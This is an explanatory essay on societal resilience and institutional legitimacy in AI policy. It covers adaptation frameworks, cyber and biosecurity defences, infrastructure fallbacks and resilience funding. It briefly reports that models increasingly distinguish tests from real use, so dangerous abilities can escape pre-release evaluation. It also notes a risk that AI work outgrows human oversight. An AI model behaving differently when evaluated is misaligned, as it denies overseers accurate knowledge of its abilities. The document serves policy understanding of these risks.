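# Societal resilience and social legitimacy as goals for managing advanced AI deployment

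## What do resilience and legitimacy mean as aims for AI policy?

Governments, researchers and AI companies now pursue societal resilience and social legitimacy as advanced AI comes into wide use. A society is resilient to AI if it can withstand harm from AI, recover from it, and adapt so that later harm is less severe. Legitimacy concerns AI institutions, meaning the companies, regulators and public agencies that build, deploy, test or govern these systems. They are legitimate in one sense if they have a right to make their decisions, and in another if the people affected believe they have that right.

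"Advanced AI" covers general-purpose systems near or beyond human ability at many tasks. It includes agents, which plan and carry out work on their own using tools such as a web browser or a company's files. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, found in February 2026 that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. As of late 2026, the strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and over a billion people use AI.

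Safety work has concentrated on the model, especially on testing its capabilities before release. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests predict risk poorly on their own. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm, and both depend partly on where and how people use the system. The same model is less dangerous in a country whose hospitals patch their software quickly and have security staff to respond to attacks.

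The companies that put AI into products also shape the risk, often without having trained a model themselves. They choose which uses to encourage, how much an agent may do without asking, and which safeguards to include. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, point out that governments have an obvious way to influence the few firms that train the largest models, because training needs vast numbers of specialised chips. Turning a finished model into an agent does not need those chips, so governments cannot influence the many companies that do it in the same way. The paper also cites the political theorist Langdon Winner's claim that people have the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it. If that holds for agents, the choices companies make now matter more than those they will make in five years.

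### Resilience

The case for resilience starts from the limits of capability restriction, which is any measure that changes what AI developers build or who can get it, such as safeguards inside a model, staged release and licensing. One limit is that these measures fail. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can escape notice before release, and that some risks appear only once a system interacts with other systems and institutions. Another limit is diffusion, the spread of a capability to more developers and users after it first appears. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download, and a malicious user can remove its protections. Gandhi and colleagues summarise a similar 2024 argument by Bernardi and co-authors that, as training gets cheaper, more groups can build powerful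 systems, some will deploy them without safeguards, and restriction will achieve less each year.

Bernardi and co-authors propose responding with adaptation, meaning changes in society that reduce the harm from AI without changing its capabilities or how widely they spread. A company that trains its model to refuse questions about making a pathogen is restricting a capability, whereas DNA synthesis firms that screen orders for dangerous sequences are helping society adapt. The screening works whichever model the customer consulted. This is a reason to add adaptation to restriction, not to abandon restriction, and Bengio and colleagues likewise present resilience as an extra layer of defence on top of technical safeguards.

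Bengio and colleagues call a society resilient if its systems can resist a shock or other harm, absorb what gets through, recover afterwards and adapt. A hospital facing an AI-assisted attack on its computers can resist by requiring a second proof of identity at login, which makes a break-in less likely. If the attackers get in anyway, staff can absorb the attack by isolating the infected part of the network and keeping the wards running on backup systems. They can recover by rebuilding the records from offline copies without paying a ransom. Society can then adapt, for instance when the hospital reports the incident to a body that uses such reports to improve defences elsewhere. Hospitals needed all of these measures before AI, and some are well established, but Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI in particular.

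This definition is wide because it includes resistance, and so covers prevention as well as recovery. The idea was originally narrower. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, distinguished two properties that ecologists had been conflating. Stability is the ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and still persist. A system can be resilient without being stable. In the forests of eastern Canada, populations of the spruce budworm, an insect, explode every few decades and kill most of the mature fir. The outbreaks make the system unstable, but they also keep fir from crowding out spruce and birch, so the mixed forest survives.

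Managing a complicated system for steady output can leave it less able to survive shocks. Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, described African grasslands where herds of wild herbivores grazed heavily and then moved on. The heavy grazing favoured deep-rooted grasses that survive drought, and the quiet periods favoured more productive grasses that do not. Ranchers replaced the wild herds with cattle at a constant, moderate density. Output rose, the productive grasses took over, and the land could then turn to woody shrub in a drought it would once have survived. Holling called quick return to normal "engineering resilience" and the size of the shock a system can take before it becomes a different system "ecological resilience". For a ball resting in a bowl, engineering resilience is how fast it rolls back after a nudge, and ecological resilience is how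 hard a push it takes to send it over the rim.

Tennison similarly argues in *AI and Resilience* that organisations buy AI to run logistics, finance or hospital beds more efficiently, but a system running at 99% of capacity has no slack left for a shock.

Disaster planners adopted the term "resilience" and have since broadened its definition. The United Nations' *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* uses it to cover resisting, absorbing, accommodating and recovering from a hazard. The UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR) later added adapting and transforming, according to its *Resilience*, but its definition still emphasises preserving and restoring a society's essential structures and functions. PreventionWeb's *Resilience*, a page for disaster planners, links the term with slogans that have different meanings, including "bounce back" and "build back better".

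Suppose that criminals use AI to clone customers' voices and talk a bank's phone staff into moving money. If the bank refunds the victims and carries on as before, it has bounced back. If it trains staff to call customers back before large transfers, it has adapted. If it stops accepting a voice as proof of identity and rebuilds its phone service around another form of proof, it has transformed that part of its business. Folke and colleagues, in a 2010 article reprinted in *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, define adaptability as adjusting within the present system and transformability as creating a new one when the present one has become untenable. Adapting well can postpone a change that a society needs. They describe an Australian farming region that kept adjusting to world markets and prospered, while land clearing and irrigation raised the water table and brought salt into its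 soil.

Gandhi and colleagues see the same tension in AI policy between preserving a system and changing it. They break a society's position into three parts:

- *Vulnerability* is the standing conditions that make a society more likely to be hurt by a given shock. For a biological attack these include a dense population and an overstretched health service.
- *Coping capacity* is the means of absorbing, answering and recovering from a shock in its immediate aftermath, such as trained responders and stocks of medicine.
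- *Adaptive capacity* is the policies and institutions that reduce risk over the medium and long term, such as DNA screening. They place transformation here too.

"AI resilience" also has two common meanings that have little to do with society's defences. In corporate IT it is a selling point. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, gathered views from more than 50 experts, who could not entirely agree on a definition. Backup teams use it to mean restoring what an AI agent has corrupted or deleted, while security teams use it to mean treating the agent as a new kind of identity. Elsewhere it means personal coping. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) applies it largely to people's ability to stay effective while AI changes their work. Both kinds of resilience matter, but they are not enough to make a society resilient. Bengio and colleagues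 use Hurricane Sandy to show how weakness in one sector defeats good preparation in another. After the storm struck New York in 2012, airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. They also note that the benefits of resilience spread so widely that any single organisation tends to underinvest in it, which is a large part of why it is a matter for public policy.

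Simons and colleagues warn that "resilience" can also become an empty political slogan that presents the technology as inevitable and leaves everyone downstream to adjust. Resilience isn't always good, either. A biased bureaucracy can be highly resilient, and Tennison notes that AI built on old data can help preserve it. Somebody has to decide which parts of a society to preserve, which to change and who bears the burden, and that raises the question of who has the right to make those decisions.

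### Legitimacy

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing people who break them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has this right. The paper is about bodies such as the World Trade Organization. An AI company does not rule in quite the same way, but when it decides what its model will refuse, or when to release a more powerful one, it binds its users and affects people who never signed up. For AI, then, normative legitimacy is best understood as a justified right to make decisions that bind or affect others, and sociological, or perceived, legitimacy as those people's belief that the decision-maker has this right.

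Perceived and normative legitimacy can each exist without the other. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to decide which claims to pay. Residents approve because the office has told them that a caseworker reviews every refusal. In fact, no caseworker does, and rejected claimants cannot appeal. The office has perceived legitimacy but not normative legitimacy, at least on any view that requires honesty and a right of appeal. Now suppose an elected parliament creates an AI regulator that holds open hearings, publishes its reasons and answers to the courts. When the regulator orders a popular chatbot offline, most users conclude that a rival company has bribed it. If they are wrong, the regulator has the right to decide, but few people believe it does.

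An institution can be normatively legitimate without being perfectly just. Buchanan and Keohane defend this lower standard because people disagree too much about what justice requires, and because any progress towards justice needs working institutions in the meantime. Legitimacy gives people a reason to follow a rule even if they dislike it. For example, a hospital that finds a legitimate regulator's reporting form badly designed should still submit it while pressing for a better one.

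Perceived legitimacy has a more practical use, which is to help a policy last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces this sense of the word to the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that faith in a social order makes it more stable than habit or self-interest can. Buchanan and Keohane argue similarly that support based on moral reasons can last even when interests shift and threats lose their force. By this reasoning, an AI policy that the public does not accept is fragile. Firms may look for ways around it, officials may apply it half-heartedly, and the next government may repeal it. This prediction from political theory is plausible, but the argument alone does not show how often it comes true for AI.

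Political scientists distinguish three sources of legitimacy. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, took two from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by and for the people. Input legitimacy comes from people having a say, so binding decisions should start from the preferences of those they bind. Output legitimacy comes from good results, which for Scharpf means solving problems that people cannot solve alone and protecting minorities from abuse of power. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the procedure between input and output. She asks whether decision-makers answer for what they do, let citizens see the relevant information, work efficiently and consult the groups concerned.

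If a public hospital brings in AI to decide which patients to see first, input legitimacy depends on whether patients or their representatives had any part in the choice. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether the hospital publishes the results of its tests of the AI and hears complaints, and output legitimacy depends on whether sick people get the right care sooner. Doing well on one does not guarantee the others. Schmidt (2019) argues in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* that good procedure is indispensable but cannot replace giving people a say or getting good results.

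These ideas come from the study of states and the European Union, and they fit AI companies imperfectly. In 1998, Scharpf worried that the people making decisions were increasingly not the people affected by them. For example, the German central bank's interest rates could put French workers out of a job, but French voters had no say in those rates. The problem is greater for a company that releases a model worldwide, because it has no electorate anywhere.

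### Legality, popularity, trust and social licence

A lawful decision can still lack legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an international body is not legitimate simply because states followed the proper legal steps to create it, since many of those states are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens. Similarly, if no statute forbids a company from releasing an AI agent, the release is legal but not necessarily legitimate.

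Legitimacy also differs from popularity, which concerns what people think of a decision rather than whether they think the decision-maker had the right to make it. Voters who lose a fair election, for example, usually dislike the result but accept it.

Trust is willingness to rely on someone, and trustworthiness is deserving that reliance. Trusting an institution to do something well is different from accepting its authority to do it. A patient may trust a company's AI to read a scan correctly and still deny that the company has any right to decide who gets treated. People may also accept a regulator's authority while expecting it to do the job badly. More trust is not always better, since people who come to rely on an untrustworthy institution are worse off than when they were sceptical.

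Social licence is informal public acceptance of an activity, beyond what the law permits. The public can withdraw it at any time, and no court can restore it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described something similar at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. *Microsoft CEO urges AI developers* (TechRadar, 2026) reported his warning that AI had to do something useful for people and countries, or "we will quickly lose even the social permission" to use scarce energy on it. The benefits he listed were all results: better health, better education, more efficient public services and more competitive firms. On those terms, a company could keep its social licence by delivering enough of these benefits, even if the public never had a say in how much energy AI should use.

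## How can a society reduce harm from AI that is already in use?

Once an AI capability has spread, a society can rarely take it back, but it can make harmful uses less common, make more of them fail, and limit the damage from those that succeed. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) organised these options into a framework, and the current debate about resilience to AI largely starts from their paper. They cited an estimate that 29 organisations had by then trained 56 models using more computing power than was needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They objected that policy for weaker AI already relied heavily on adaptation, while work on the most advanced systems went mostly into changing the models or limiting access to them. They compared this with climate policy, where mitigation cuts emissions and adaptation prepares for the warming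 that still occurs. They cited an OECD estimate that adaptation gets 27% of climate finance.

### From a capability to its harm

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm through five steps. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal tailors an email to trick one person into giving away access.

1. *Development.* A company builds a model that writes fluent, personal messages.
2. *Diffusion.* The model becomes available to many users, criminals among them.
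3. *Use.* A criminal has it write emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer.
4. *Initial harm.* An employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into the company's files.
5. *Impact.* The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

Capability restriction intervenes in the development and diffusion of AI. Adaptation takes both as given and can intervene at three later points.

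A society *avoids* harm by making harmful use of AI rarer. Companies can keep staff names and contact details off the web so that criminals have less information to use, and courts can punish fraud heavily enough to deter it. Bernardi and colleagues count a prison sentence as avoidance, even though it comes after the crime, because the threat of it deters the next offender. A society *defends* itself by making harmful use fail more often. A manufacturer whose files a foreign state wants to steal can train its staff to recognise phishing, install software that flags suspicious messages, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval each time. A society *remedies* harm by limiting the damage from a successful attack. The manufacturer might have planted false documents among the real ones. Its government might also make it less tempting for the company's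 engineers to work for the foreign state, which often needs their unwritten know-how to use the files.

Because avoidance, defence and remedy each change a different quantity, their effects multiply. Take an invented case in which criminals make 1,000 phishing attempts on a region's businesses in a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $20,000. The expected loss is:

1,000 × 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000,000

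The region then cuts attempts by 20%, trains staff so that only 3% of attempts succeed, and gets banks to freeze stolen transfers faster, which halves the loss per case. The expected loss falls to:

800 × 0.03 × $10,000 = $240,000

Used alone, the three measures would have left losses of $800,000, $600,000 and $500,000 respectively. Together they leave 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24 of the original loss, a cut of 76%. Each measure saves less money once the others are in place. Halving the loss per case saves $500,000 if the region does nothing else, but only $240,000 if it has already reduced attempts and successes. Adding up the savings from each measure used alone would therefore give $1.1 million, more than the $1 million the region was losing.

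This calculation assumes that the measures are independent, which they may not be. If the 200 attempts that disappear were the clumsiest and would all have failed anyway, 50 attacks still succeed and avoidance has prevented no losses. The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't improve. If a better model let criminals make ten times as many attempts, the region's measures would still prevent 76% of the loss, but the remaining $2.4 million would be more than the region lost before it adapted. Adaptation therefore doesn't guarantee that harm falls over time.

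Phishing suits the framework well because somebody intends the harm and acts at an identifiable moment. Bernardi and colleagues also apply the framework to a slower danger that nobody intends, in which institutions hand more and more important decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better than people. The AI's work may eventually become too difficult for people to check, so they rely on other AI systems to audit it. Regulators could avoid this by limiting automation in high-stakes fields until the systems are proven, much as they require trials for new drugs. Institutions could defend against it by requiring human approval, auditing decisions before acting on them, and protecting whistleblowers. As a remedy, a government agency could remove a harmful AI from a critical role, but by then people may no longer have enough control to do that.

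The distinction between adaptation and capability restriction is also unclear in this example. Bernardi and colleagues include investment in making AI systems act as people wish, even when people cannot supervise them, as part of defence. But a developer who does this is changing the model, which looks more like capability restriction under the paper's own definition.

### Choosing measures and testing them

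Listing possible measures is much easier than knowing which are worth the money. Bernardi and colleagues propose a three-step cycle that a society repeats as AI changes.

The first step is to identify, forecast and assess risks. Analysts write a threat model, an account of how a particular use of AI could lead to a particular harm, and update it as information arrives. Companies can report large training runs before starting them, which shows where new capabilities are likely to appear. Tests before release can reveal dangerous abilities, and usage data after release can show which sectors are adopting the system and for what. Incident reports show where harm has occurred. These reports are harder to interpret than the evidence on smoking, because AI's part in a harm is often indirect. For example, a hospital that is hacked may never learn whether the attacker used AI.

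The second step is to identify possible responses and choose among them. Sometimes the best response does not exist yet, as was once true of airbags for car crashes. Decision-makers need to compare what each response costs, how much harm it prevents and which beneficial uses it hinders. Bernardi and colleagues suggest modelling, controlled trials and natural experiments for this. For example, a bank could give anti-fraud training to a random half of its branches and compare the two halves' losses a year later.

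The third step is to implement the chosen responses and measure whether they work, so that a society can expand, change or drop them. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to be difficult even when experts know what to do. Sectors may understand the risk differently, institutions may lack money or technical staff, and some responses require several countries to act together. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and they have much less time to respond to AI. Bernardi and colleagues therefore also recommend staged release, in which a company makes a new system available gradually. This restricts access to the system, but its purpose here is to give everyone else time to complete the cycle.

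Bernardi and colleagues define "resilience" as the capacity to carry out this cycle. This is narrower than Bengio and colleagues' definition, which also covers resisting and absorbing a shock. By the first definition, a country with excellent defences against last year's scams is not resilient if nobody is tracking new ones.

Few AI measures have reached the third step. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues judged current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". They considered procedures for responding to cyber incidents relatively mature, and software for detecting AI-generated content still at an early stage. Many of the measures they list are based on precedents that did not involve AI, so the case for a measure usually rests on its record against older threats or on an argument about why it should work.

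### Cyber defence and patching

Software contains flaws that let attackers in, and defenders try to find and fix them first. To fix a flaw, the developer has to write a correction, called a patch, and then every organisation that runs the software has to install it. AI can help both sides find flaws faster. Bernardi and colleagues hope that defenders can keep ahead because the newest models tend to be more capable than those available to the public. If an AI company gives defenders early access to a new model, they can repair flaws before criminals have a model good enough to find them.

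A head start for defenders reduces harm only if operators finish repairs before criminals catch up. If defenders have a six-month lead and a small water company takes nine months to install a patch, attackers have three months to use the flaw. Better models for finding flaws do little to shorten that delay, which comes from short staffing and equipment that operators cannot easily switch off.

Two American efforts try to improve the software itself. In the AI Cyber Challenge, leading AI companies work with the US government on systems that secure critical software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, also funds TRACTOR, a project that aims to translate old C programs into the programming language Rust. Rust prevents most of the memory errors that attackers exploit in C programs, so a successful translation removes most of these errors without anyone having to find each one.

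OpenAI has tried more directly to help the organisations that patch slowly. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published on 3 September 2026, it committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber models, training, technical support and partnerships. According to The Standard's *OpenAI commits US1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, the scheme starts with American water utilities, grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits. A week earlier, OpenAI, other large technology companies and more than 100 other firms had warned that time to strengthen defences was running short.

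There is little evidence of how well defensive measures work. Bengio and colleagues mention that Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. This is good evidence that AI can stop a real attack, but one success doesn't show how often it does. Older measures, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, have a longer record, though mostly against human attackers. In August 2026, SecureBio, an organisation that works on pandemic defence and tests AI models for biological risk, described how quickly AI has begun to carry out attacks with less human direction. About a year earlier, people were still directing each step of AI-assisted cybercrime. A few months later, Anthropic reported a large attack that ran without much human involvement, and by August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that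 their models had broken into other companies' real systems during security tests.

A $1 billion commitment also measures effort rather than results. A more informative measure would be how long participating utilities take to install an urgent patch before and after they join, compared with similar utilities that did not join.

### DNA screening and outbreak detection

A person who has learned from an AI model how to build a dangerous virus still needs the physical material. DNA synthesis firms that screen orders compare each one with a database of dangerous sequences, and they can also check who the customer is. This is avoidance in Bernardi and colleagues' terms, because it denies the attacker a resource. Students and scientists can still use AI models for help with virology, whereas filtering the subject out of a model would hinder them as well as attackers.

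Screening has two weaknesses. It depends on nearly every supplier taking part, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't screen. It also cannot catch threats that are missing from the database it checks against. SecureBio notes that an attacker could evade outbreak detection by engineering a pathogen to match nothing on the lists of known threats. The same method could in principle get an order past screening. Screening should still stop less skilled attackers, but its effect is hard to measure because people it deters never place an order.

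Outbreak detection is a later safeguard, used once an attack or a natural outbreak has begun. SecureBio tests wastewater and nasal swabs with metagenomic sequencing, which reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, so no one has to choose in advance what to look for. It then uses software to look for signs of genetic engineering. SecureBio says it has shown that this method works, but not yet that it works fast enough to provide meaningful protection. It takes 14 days to get a usable result after a sample is collected.

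In August 2026 SecureBio announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, to cut the time between collecting a sample and raising an alarm to three days within a year. Most of the gain should come from faster transport of samples, automated laboratory preparation and quicker data processing, which require little new science. SecureBio will also use the money to extend swab collection to three more cities and pay specialists to look for gaps that an attacker could exploit. If infections in an outbreak doubled every five and a half days, an alarm 11 days earlier would reach health officials when there were a quarter as many cases. The benefit would depend on how well officials could respond with contact tracing, quarantine and stocks of medicine.

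This measure is among the easiest discussed here to evaluate, because it has a deadline and a numerical target, and testers can check whether the system detects samples they have prepared. Meeting the target would not protect a whole country, which SecureBio expects would cost significantly more. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have an advantage over defenders in biology, and that AI may increase it.

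### Critical infrastructure

AI can damage power, water or transport in two ways, according to a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Someone may use AI to attack these services, or the AI that operators have built into them may fail or prove vulnerable. Patching mostly addresses attacks, so operators also need to be able to keep the service running when their own AI stops working or gives wrong instructions.

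*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 3 December 2026) argues that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they are learning to guard against its risks. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems they still struggle with. The consequences of failure differ between sectors. A faulty model at a bank might send someone an unnecessary fraud alert, while a faulty control system at a utility could cut off electricity or water.

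AI and infrastructure depend on each other, because AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. A power cut at a data centre could disable an AI system that engineers were relying on to restore the power. Market concentration adds to the danger. In an earlier paper, the same three authors warned about how much of daily life had come to depend on a handful of cloud computing companies, and several large outages have since illustrated the risk.

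In the Carnegie agenda, Pendleton and colleagues call on federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations to start applying well-established practices for bringing risky technology into critical systems now. They argue that companies are currently investing so much in AI that they can afford to build resilience in, but that once infrastructure depends on a particular design, changing it may be impractical or far too expensive. The internet precedent is good evidence for this urgency but weaker evidence for any particular remedy, since utilities are still struggling with the problem.

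Some practical measures are familiar. PCAST, a council of outside experts that advises the US president, recommended in 2024 that essential services have minimum delivery goals. A water company, for example, might state how much drinking water it must still supply during a breakdown. Bernardi and colleagues add backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid. Bengio and colleagues' examples include designing systems so that people can keep critical functions going when the AI fails.

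Pendleton and colleagues expect that as AI replaces people, there will be fewer opportunities for anyone to intervene in time. A utility that wants a human fallback would have to keep staff who can run the plant by hand and give them regular practice, which costs some of the money it adopted AI to save. It can easily test the fallback by switching the AI off during a quiet period and seeing whether the staff can cope.

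### Media literacy and provenance

AI-generated images, voices and articles can mislead voters or help criminals impersonate someone. In media literacy programmes, teachers, journalists and governments explain what AI can fabricate and how to check a suspicious claim, to help people avoid being fooled. Provenance systems let a camera or editing program attach a record of where a picture came from and how it was edited, which other software can verify. This helps honest sources prove that their material is genuine. A missing record doesn't show that a picture is fake, because the picture may have come from an older camera.

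Detection software is meant to identify AI-generated content so that a platform can label or remove it. Some developers make detection easier by adding a watermark, a hidden signal in the model's output. Bernardi and colleagues treat watermarking as a change to the model or how a company releases it, and therefore as a form of capability restriction. Like other capability restrictions, it can be avoided, because a person who wants to deceive others can use a model that doesn't add a watermark.

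Literacy programmes could also do harm if they teach only suspicion. Bernardi and colleagues describe the "liar's dividend", the advantage a public figure gains by dismissing real evidence as fake once people believe they cannot tell the difference. For example, students might reject 50% of fake videos and 10% of real ones before a course, and 70% of fakes and 30% of real ones after it. An evaluator who tested them only on fakes would report a 20-point improvement, even though the students had become more suspicious of all videos and no better at telling real from fake.

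If deception succeeds anyway, platforms and news organisations can publish corrections and notify people who saw the deceptive content. For a manipulated election, Bernardi and colleagues suggest an open and impartial investigation and, in extreme cases, a new vote. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections, but this remedy is drastic and needs robust evidence of manipulation.

Bengio and colleagues describe detection as immature and note that the right measures vary with language, region and income. A course that helps English-speaking students judge news websites may do little for people who get their news from voice messages in another language. Funding for this work has been modest. Microsoft and OpenAI's Societal Resilience Fund, which supports research on watermarking and public education about AI, has $2 million.

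### The UK's Societal Resilience team

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has set up a team to collect some of the missing evidence. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* gives the team the job of monitoring how people deploy the most capable systems in different settings and of advising the government on the risks. The team chose its priorities by asking which serious harms could come from current or near-term AI and which of those it could feasibly track and reduce. It started with four:

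- *Critical overreliance*, where operators of energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications depend too heavily on AI.
- *Emotional dependence* on human-like AI companions, especially among young and vulnerable people.
- *Fraud and crime*, where AI makes scams more convincing and lets criminals run more of them.
- *Financial instability*, where many AI agents make interconnected decisions and could set off a crash.

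The team's work follows much of Bernardi and colleagues' cycle. The team maps where people use AI, including unapproved uses, and studies which groups are most at risk and how individual harms could spread into a wider crisis. It is also building systems to monitor these risks over time, and it stress-tests possible technical and political solutions. Its methods include running experiments with AI users and collecting data from the web.

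AISI also funds outside researchers, including through a Challenge Fund for the four priority areas. Bengio and colleagues report that AISI awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for projects to safeguard societal systems. This is little money for such a wide range of problems, but finding out which measures fail is useful in itself and costs far less than installing them nationwide.

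### The OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience programme

The largest sums for resilience come from the OpenAI Foundation. *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay online by early June 2026, introduced the foundation's AI Resilience programme. Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who wrote it, says the early team thought AI's benefits depended mainly on solving alignment, the technical problem of making models do what people intend. He now thinks alignment is only one part of what is needed. He compares AI to electricity, which killed workers and bystanders until societies developed insulation, circuit breakers, wiring codes and independent testing laboratories. Those safeguards took decades to develop, and he expects societies to have only years to adapt to AI.

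The programme has four areas. The bio-resilience work favours defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and early detection. The cyber-resilience work concentrates on important organisations that cannot afford the security large companies buy. The work on young people will begin with independent research into how AI affects their learning, development and relationships. The AI model safety work covers independent evaluation and alignment research. Much of this safety work changes the models themselves, so it falls outside adaptation as Bernardi and colleagues define it, and the programme's total spending overstates what the Foundation spends on society's own defences.

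The Foundation's announcements also combine different programmes and stages of commitment. Only the last row of the table describes a grant to a named recipient for a resilience measure.

| Amount | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | AI resilience together with life sciences and curing disease | Pledge for "the years ahead" |
| More than $1 billion | Several programmes | Spending the Foundation expected over the year from mid-2026 |
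| $1 billion | All programmes | Approved in the eight months to early December 2026, with several hundred million dollars paid out |
| More than $130 million | AI Resilience programme | Grants the Foundation was still finalising in mid-2026 |
| $17.2 million | SecureBio's outbreak detection | Grant announced in August 2026 |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money more than once. The figures for approved and paid grants come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing. They don't show how much went to resilience. Zaremba promised to publish the $130 million in grants soon, but at the start of October his essay was still the latest news of the programme on the OpenAI Foundation website. If the $130 million includes the SecureBio grant, that grant is about 13% of the total.

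The $1 billion the Foundation approved in 2026 is a large increase over its earlier giving, though much of the money has not yet reached recipients. Its predecessor's yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to Fortune (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that the Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025 and that its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of that year.

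SecureBio's grant raises a question about independence, because another part of SecureBio evaluates OpenAI's models before release. SecureBio says the grant can pay only for detection and doesn't limit what it publishes, and that its evaluation team has separate leadership and budgets. Those are sensible protections against direct pressure, but an organisation hoping for another grant might still become a little less critical without anyone asking it to.

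Separately, OpenAI announced grants in August to 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and societal resilience, in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The projects share $1 million in funding and up to $1 million in other support, according to *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026). One of them, run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an international system for sharing warnings about biological threats from AI, according to Scientific American's report on OpenAI's funding for research to prevent AI-assisted bioweapons. The $1 billion for cyber defence is much larger, but a good part of it is access to OpenAI's own products, so its value depends on the prices OpenAI sets.

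OpenAI has also used access as a defence in biology. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (May 2026) describes a programme that offers a specialised biology model to vetted developers and US government partners who work on pandemic preparedness. The programme helps defenders adapt, but it also depends on restricting access, because defenders keep their advantage only while attackers cannot get an equally good model.

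## When is resilience enough, and when must AI itself be restricted?

The dispute over whether to prevent dangers or get better at surviving them is older than AI. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation and resilience. *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007) quotes his definition of anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind", which tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. A government uses anticipation when it bans a drug it expects to be harmful. A country is resilient if its drug companies can quickly develop a treatment for a new disease, because it can then cope with a danger nobody predicted.

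Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy. His main reason, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, was that many serious risks come as surprises. Money spent on preventing a predicted danger helps little if a different one arrives, while wealth, knowledge and spare capacity help against almost anything. But in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) made an exception for a society so fragile that the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe. They concluded that such a society would need to anticipate the difficulties it could not recover from. Much of the dispute about AI is over how many of its dangers fall under that exception.

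In AI policy, "resilience" now includes measures such as DNA screening, which Wildavsky would have called anticipation. So the current dispute is more about whether to restrict AI companies or strengthen everyone else's defences than about whether to act before or after the harm.

### The case for relying mainly on resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to change the world much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks and warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence could make things much worse.

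They expect AI to affect employment slowly because firms must first build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. A criminal doesn't have to do any of that, so the argument about misuse depends on whether defenders can gain as much from a new capability as attackers do, rather than on slow adoption.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the economic argument but not the one about misuse. He thought AI's unforeseen abilities, especially in hacking and biology, justified extraordinary government measures. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They judge how extraordinary a measure is by how much it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens companies not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. They don't rule such measures out, but they want stronger justification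 for them.

Critics of restriction mainly object that it would achieve too little. The effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, they argue, because its core techniques are well known and rivals can match the best models within months. A government determined to stop AI from spreading would have to license new models and restrict open-weight ones, and might end up limiting where AI researchers could travel. It would then have to decide whether to restrict the next powerful technology too.

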